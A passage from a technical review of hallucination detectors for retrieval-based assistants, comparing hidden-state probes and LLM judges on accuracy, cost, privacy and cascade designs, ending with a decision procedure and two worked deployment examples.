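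The two-pass method also did worse on other datasets. With the 14B scorer, its AUROC was 0.700 on meeting summaries from TofuEval and 0.603 on short answers from RAGBench. If the scorer learned a fact in training, it may assign a high probability to a supported sentence even without the passage. Adding the passage then changes the probability little, and the method wrongly flags the sentence. The passage can also raise the probability of an invented sentence on the same topic, so the method misses it. Bouke therefore recommends using the method to choose which sentences people should check first, not to block answers automatically.

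### Labels and refitting

The cost per answer doesn't include setting up the detector. For a probe, the largest part of setup may be labeling. Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090 answers that people had already labeled, but an operator whose documents are very different may need new labels.

If each new label costs $1, a set of that size would cost $15,090, enough for about 3.8 million direct judgments by GPT-5.1 at $0.004 each. At 40,000 answers a month, that money would cover almost eight years of judging. The costs are much closer when a detector needs only a few labels. The distance measure of Yu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.912 with 50 labeled answers, 0.942 with 200 and 0.943 with 1,000, all on constructed errors. A judge also needs some labeled answers for testing.

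Fitting a probe takes little computing time. Rathmayr and colleagues needed 14 to 50 minutes per observer on an A100, including the forward passes over all the training answers. Chen and colleagues report about eight GPU-hours for their more elaborate method. Changing the observer means refitting the probe, and a new model family also requires a new search for the best layer. A judge needs no refitting, but the operator should retest it whenever the provider changes the model.

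Storage depends on how much of the hidden states the researcher keeps. Salehmohamed and colleagues stored the states from every layer, which took 24 MB per answer. At that rate, RAGTruth's training answers would take about 360 GB. Storing one averaged vector of 4,096 numbers per answer would take about 250 MB in total, but the researcher would have to run the model again to try another layer.

### Getting hidden states from a live server

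Research tools for reading hidden states usually run one experiment at a time, while a production server handles many requests at once. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that connects probes to such servers, and the account illustrates the engineering involved.

The server software vLLM combines tokens from many requests into one table of hidden states. The requests in the table change at every step, so the library must match rows to answers again each time. In some models, vLLM also delays adding a layer's result to the residual stream. Simply reading the hidden state would then return only the feed-forward block's output, and a probe trained on the full state would give unreliable scores without any error message.

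The library relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, so it runs only with versions that Khatri has tested. By default, it also does not run when the server splits a model across several worker processes, which is often done with large models.

A probe that runs during generation can also slow it down. Khatri estimates the added delay per token as

delay = Σ m × (t_capture + t_probe)

The sum covers all the probes in use, and m is the number of hidden states each one reads at that step. If one probe reads one layer and takes a total of 0.5 milliseconds per check, checking every token of a 200-token answer adds 100 milliseconds, while checking once at the end adds 0.5 milliseconds. The probe can also run in parallel without delaying the answer, but then it can't stop the answer partway through, and it may miss some tokens if it falls behind.

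### Sending private text to an outside judge

A commercial judge receives the question, the evidence and the answer, which may include medical records or confidential contracts. Yu and colleagues give this privacy risk as a reason to use the generator's own states. An operator can also keep the text private by running an observer or an open judge on its own machines, but this requires the extra forward pass.

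If the generator is a commercial service, its provider has already seen the evidence. Choosing a judge from a different provider to reduce self-preference exposes that private text to another company, while using the same provider doesn't. Stored hidden states also need protection, because they come from the same text and may reveal parts of it.

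## Combining the two methods and choosing between them

An operator can average the scores of two detectors, send only the uncertain answers to the detector that uses more compute, or use a score that takes little compute to decide which answers get extra computation. The first two options help only if the detectors make different mistakes.

### Averaging two scores

The weighted average of a text-based score and a probe score is

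s = α s_text + (1 − α) s_probe

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose a text classifier gives the library answer a suspicion score of 0.30 and a probe gives it 0.80. With α = 0.45, the average is 0.135 + 0.44 = 0.575. A threshold of 0.5 would then flag the answer, although the text classifier alone would have passed it.

In their most accurate detector, Rathmayr and colleagues used this weight to average the scores of the 14B probe and the larger LettuceDetect. It reached an AUROC of 0.924 on RAGTruth, against 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone and 0.894 for the probe. The gain over LettuceDetect was 0.070 when they scored the six generators separately, so pooling the generators does not explain it. Calibration error fell to 0.037, from 0.101 for LettuceDetect and 0.073 for the probe. They chose α on the test set, but equal weights gave almost the same AUROC. F1 depended more on the weight,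 at 0.820 with the chosen α and 0.804 with equal weights, against 0.792 for LettuceDetect alone.

Averaging the two scores helps less the more strongly they are correlated. Suppose two equally accurate detectors have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores within each group, supported and unsupported answers. Averaging then multiplies the separation between the groups (the difference in mean score divided by the standard deviation) by √(2/(1 + ρ)). If each detector has an AUROC of 0.88, their average reaches 0.95 when ρ is 0, 0.91 when it is 0.5 and 0.89 when it is 0.9.

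The two scores also need comparable scales. Many judges give verdict probabilities that are mostly very close to 0 or 1, while a probe's scores may be spread over the middle. In a plain average, the judge's score would then determine which answer ranks higher in nearly every pair where the judge passed one answer and flagged the other. Replacing each score with its rank before averaging avoids this.

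### When a further signal adds nothing

Bouke tested whether measures of how much a sentence depends on its evidence could improve existing checkers. A logistic regression combined each checker's score with these measures. The figures are AUROCs for RAGTruth sentences:

| Checker | Alone | With the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, by chunk | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.765 |
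| AlignScore, by chunk | 0.765 | 0.815 |
| MiniCheck, by chunk | 0.792 | 0.832 |
| MiniCheck, full evidence | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| Prompted 14B judge | 0.853 | 0.844 |

ContextCite removes random parts of the evidence to estimate which parts influenced a sentence. Adding its measures raised the scores of the four weaker checkers by 0.03 to 0.07 but did not help the two strongest. For MiniCheck, adding them to the chunk version gave the same result as supplying all the evidence at once. On TofuEval, the measures lowered the judge's AUROC from 0.881 to 0.851.

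These results don't prove that the judge already had all the information in the measures. Adding only sentence length and perplexity lowered its AUROC on RAGTruth to 0.798, so the method of combining the scores may itself have worsened detection, and Bouke tested only one such method.

Error rates alone can also make two detectors look more complementary than they are. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared judges on 2,675 RAGTruth answers in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*. Perplexity's decision model and gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose generative model, both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. The Perplexity model missed 31.5% of unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of supported ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. This pattern could appear because the models make different kinds of mistake. It would also appear if they ranked the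 answers identically but one had a stricter threshold, in which case averaging their rankings would gain nothing. To tell these cases apart, an operator has to compare both models' scores on the same answers.

### Sending only uncertain answers to the costlier detector

In a cascade, a cheap detector scores every answer and passes some of them to a costlier one. The expected cost per answer is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

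where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one and e the share of answers passed on. If the checks cost $0.0002 and $0.004 and the cascade passes on 30% of answers, the average is $0.0002 + 0.3 × $0.004 = $0.0014, or 35% of the cost of judging every answer.

A cascade saves money only if e is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is 95% in this example. But an observer needs nearly as many operations as a judge of the same size, so a cascade that pairs them would save money only if it passed on no more than a few percent of answers. A cascade makes most sense when the generator has already computed the hidden states or when the first model is much smaller. Answers that go through both checks also take longer, which the average cost does not show.

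Rathmayr and colleagues tried a cascade as well as averaging. Their first stage combined LettuceDetect with measures of word overlap and similarity and settled about 54% of answers in a large mixed collection. The probe scored the rest, and its score replaced the first one. The cascade raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 over LettuceDetect alone, at most about half the gain from averaging. F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042, even with the best threshold.

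They attribute the lower F1 to the mixture of scores. The settled answers keep scores near zero while the probe's scores spread over the middle, so no single threshold suits both groups. This explanation seems incomplete, because the first stage settled answers using cut-offs of 0.09 and 0.79, and any threshold between those values should leave its decisions unchanged and apply only to the probe's scores. Two other features may matter more. Replacing the first score discards the text-based evidence on the answers that are hardest to classify. And if the first stage wrongly settles an unsupported answer near zero, the probe never scores it, whereas in an average a high probe score could still raise it. The comparison with averaging is also inexact because the first stage has extra inputs.

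A cascade that averaged the scores did better on another task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. A probe scored every conversation using hidden states that Llama-3.3-70B would already have computed. The cascade then sent the conversations nearest the median score to a language-model monitor and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor, sending it 40% of conversations was as accurate as sending it all of them. The cascade typically matched a monitor's performance with a half to a third of the compute.

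It did not beat the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Combining the probe with a prompted Gemma-3-1B did much worse than the probe alone. Averaging the two scores was more consistent than replacing the probe's score with the prompted model's or keeping the higher of the two, which fits the results on RAGTruth.

Choosing conversations near the median worked partly because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was close to the boundary between the classes. If only 9% of an assistant's answers are unsupported, the median answer is almost certainly supported, and the judge would mostly grade easy cases. An operator should instead send the judge answers that score close to a decision threshold, such as the cut-off for human review. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using the median rule in a deployed system.

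Cascades can also work without hidden states. Liu and colleagues built theirs from three decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict and no text. The most accurate model decides unless its confidence is low, in which case the next one takes over. If the first two models pass on shares r₁ and r₂ of the answers they receive, the cost is

cost = c₁ + r₁c₂ + r₁r₂c₃

For RAGTruth, the three most accurate models cost $0.09, $0.22 and $0.18 to run on all 2,675 answers. Even if each of the first two passed half of the answers it received to the next, the cascade would cost about $0.25, while gpt-6-sol cost $10.97. Cascades beat the best single decision model on three of five types of error, by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points of balanced accuracy. These gains are probably overestimated, because Liu and colleagues chose the best of 36 settings using the same items they tested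 on.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared switching between two signals with using them together. The signals were disagreement among sampled answers and the generator's token probabilities, neither of which checks an answer against evidence. One detector used disagreement when the samples differed and a classifier on token probabilities when they all agreed. Another always fed both signals to one classifier. On GPT-5.4's answers, this combined classifier beat the switching detector that used the same disagreement measure on five of seven datasets. But a simple score using only token probabilities also beat the combined classifier on five of the seven. No dataset had more than 200 examples.

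### Deciding where extra computation goes

A score that takes little compute can also determine which problems to retry. Gulati and Wunder had two models each solve GSM8K problems once, then sampled five new solutions for the 10% of problems with the most suspicious scores and took a majority vote. Retrying a share m of problems this way takes an average of 1 + 5m solutions per problem, or 1.5 here.

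| | Llama 3.1 8B (weak judge) | Gemma 3 12B (strong judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one solution | 82.5% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy with new solutions for every problem | 89.5% | 95.1% |
| Probe's gain over choosing 10% at random | 2.20 points | 0.89 points |
| Probe's gain over the judge's choice of 10% | 1.22 points (0.23 to 2.14) | 0.00 points (−0.30 to 0.38) |

For Llama, the probe led to about 16 more correct answers out of 1,308 than the judge did. With the probe's choices, the model got about two-fifths of the possible gain using a tenth of the extra solutions. For Gemma, the judge chose equally well, so reading the hidden states had no benefit. A classifier using much simpler signals, such as length and other surface features, still beat random choice by 1.21 and 0.59 points.

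A score that predicts errors doesn't necessarily predict which errors another attempt will fix. When Llama got new solutions for every problem, the vote corrected 120 wrong answers and replaced 28 correct ones with wrong ones. The same limit would apply to the library assistant. If the passage contains nothing about membership, five new answers from it can't support a claim about fees, so searching for another passage would be a better use of the computation.

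A probe can also decide whether a question needs a stronger system before the model has written anything. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router that reads the model's hidden states for the question and sends risky questions to a stronger system. (It differs in design from the DRIFT probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested.) On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 85.7% of the time overall, 91.6% on the 80% of questions that the probe rated safest, and 95.6% on the safest 60%. It was therefore right on about 62% of the riskiest 20%, so if the router sent those questions on, most would not have needed the stronger system.

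Bhatnagar and colleagues report no accuracy for the complete router, and by their own statistics the model answered 56.7% of this dataset correctly, not 85.7%. The model also answered from memory, without documents. On RAGTruth, probes at the end of the prompt did little better than chance, so this kind of routing seems a poor way to predict invented details.

### Checking before and after the answer

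Whether the evidence is sufficient to answer a question at all is easier to check in advance. Parchiev and colleagues added two gates to SimpleMem, a system that stores facts from past conversations and retrieves them to answer later questions. One gate refuses a question if the retrieved facts don't cover it. The other withholds an answer that those facts don't support. They tested probes on the generator's hidden states and GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, then repeated the test with two other memory systems. The table gives accuracy on the answers that users received:

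| Memory system | No gates | Both gates, probes | Both gates, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 62.4% | 76.8% (33.0% unanswered) | 79.3% (35.9% unanswered) |
| Mem0 | 37.8% | 46.9% (36.4% unanswered) | 51.0% (38.0% unanswered) |
| LightMem | 50.2% | 55.3% (36.4% unanswered) | 64.5% (36.4% unanswered) |

The higher accuracy comes with fewer correct answers. Without gates, SimpleMem answers about 62 of 100 questions correctly and 38 wrongly. With both probe gates, it answers about 51 correctly and 16 wrongly, and leaves 33 unanswered. The gates therefore lose 11 correct answers but avoid 22 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a correct answer does good. With the judge, SimpleMem gives about 51 correct and 13 wrong answers.

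On SimpleMem, the judge was better at refusing questions in advance (72.5% accuracy with that gate alone, against 69.9% for the probe), and the probe was better at checking finished answers (71.7% against 68.8%). That suggests using a judge for the first gate and a probe for the second, but Parchiev and colleagues report no results for that combination. On the other two systems, the judge was also better at checking finished answers. All these results may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers set the cut-offs using scores from the same questions they tested on.

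### A procedure for choosing

An operator can work through six questions in this order:

1. Can the detector get at hidden states? If the operator runs the generator, consider a probe on its states. If not, consider an observer. Without the weights of any suitable model, the choice is a judge.
2. Are there labeled answers from this assistant? Without them, start with a prompted judge and label a few hundred answers to test it. With more, train a probe and compare the two. A small set can be enough to adapt an existing probe, as McKenzie and colleagues found a clear improvement from 32 examples. With thousands, fine-tune a judge as well.
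3. How many answers are there, and how long can users wait? If a judge is affordable and fast enough for every answer, a cascade adds complexity for little benefit.
4. How many answers can people review? Compare the detectors by the share of errors they find at that budget. If software will block answers automatically, compare them at a low false-alarm rate instead. At a rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe found 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor 55%.
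5. Does someone need a written reason? A probe gives none, but a judge can write one for the flagged answers alone.
6. How often will the model, the prompt or the subject change? A probe needs new tests, and perhaps new labels, after each change. If there are no labels for such a test, Gulati and Wunder recommend falling back on the judge.

Suppose the council's assistant uses a closed commercial model and writes 5,000 answers a month. The council has no labeled answers, and the web pages change constantly. Two officers can check 50 answers a week, and they need to tell other departments which sentence is wrong. A prompted judge is the better choice. It costs $20 a month at $0.004 per answer, and the officers can use its verdict probability to rank the answers. An observer would need labels, and saving part of $20 would not justify collecting them. The officers should check some answers at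 random as well as the most suspicious ones, because otherwise they will never see the errors that the judge misses.

Suppose an insurer runs an open 14B model on its own servers to summarize three million customer calls a month. It has 8,000 labeled summaries and changes the model once a year. Claims staff need a warning within a fifth of a second, and reviewers can read 15,000 summaries a month, or 0.5% of the total. A probe on the model's internal states is the better starting point, because judging every summary at $0.004 each would cost $12,000 a month and a call to an outside judge would take too long.

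Reviewers need to know why a summary was flagged, so the insurer could have a judge on its own servers grade the 60,000 summaries that the probe ranks as most suspicious. The judge would run overnight and quote the relevant part of each call. At the same price per judgment, this would cost $240 a month. The insurer would then average the two rankings to select the 15,000 summaries for review.

The insurer should check that this second stage finds more errors than the probe alone. If it keeps 2,000 of its labeled summaries for testing, the top 0.5% is only ten summaries, so it will also need results from the first weeks of review. When the insurer changes the model, it should label new summaries and retest the probe before relying on the probe's warnings again. Until then, the judge can grade a random tenth of the summaries overnight, for about $1,200 a month, and reviewers can work from the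 judge's ranking.
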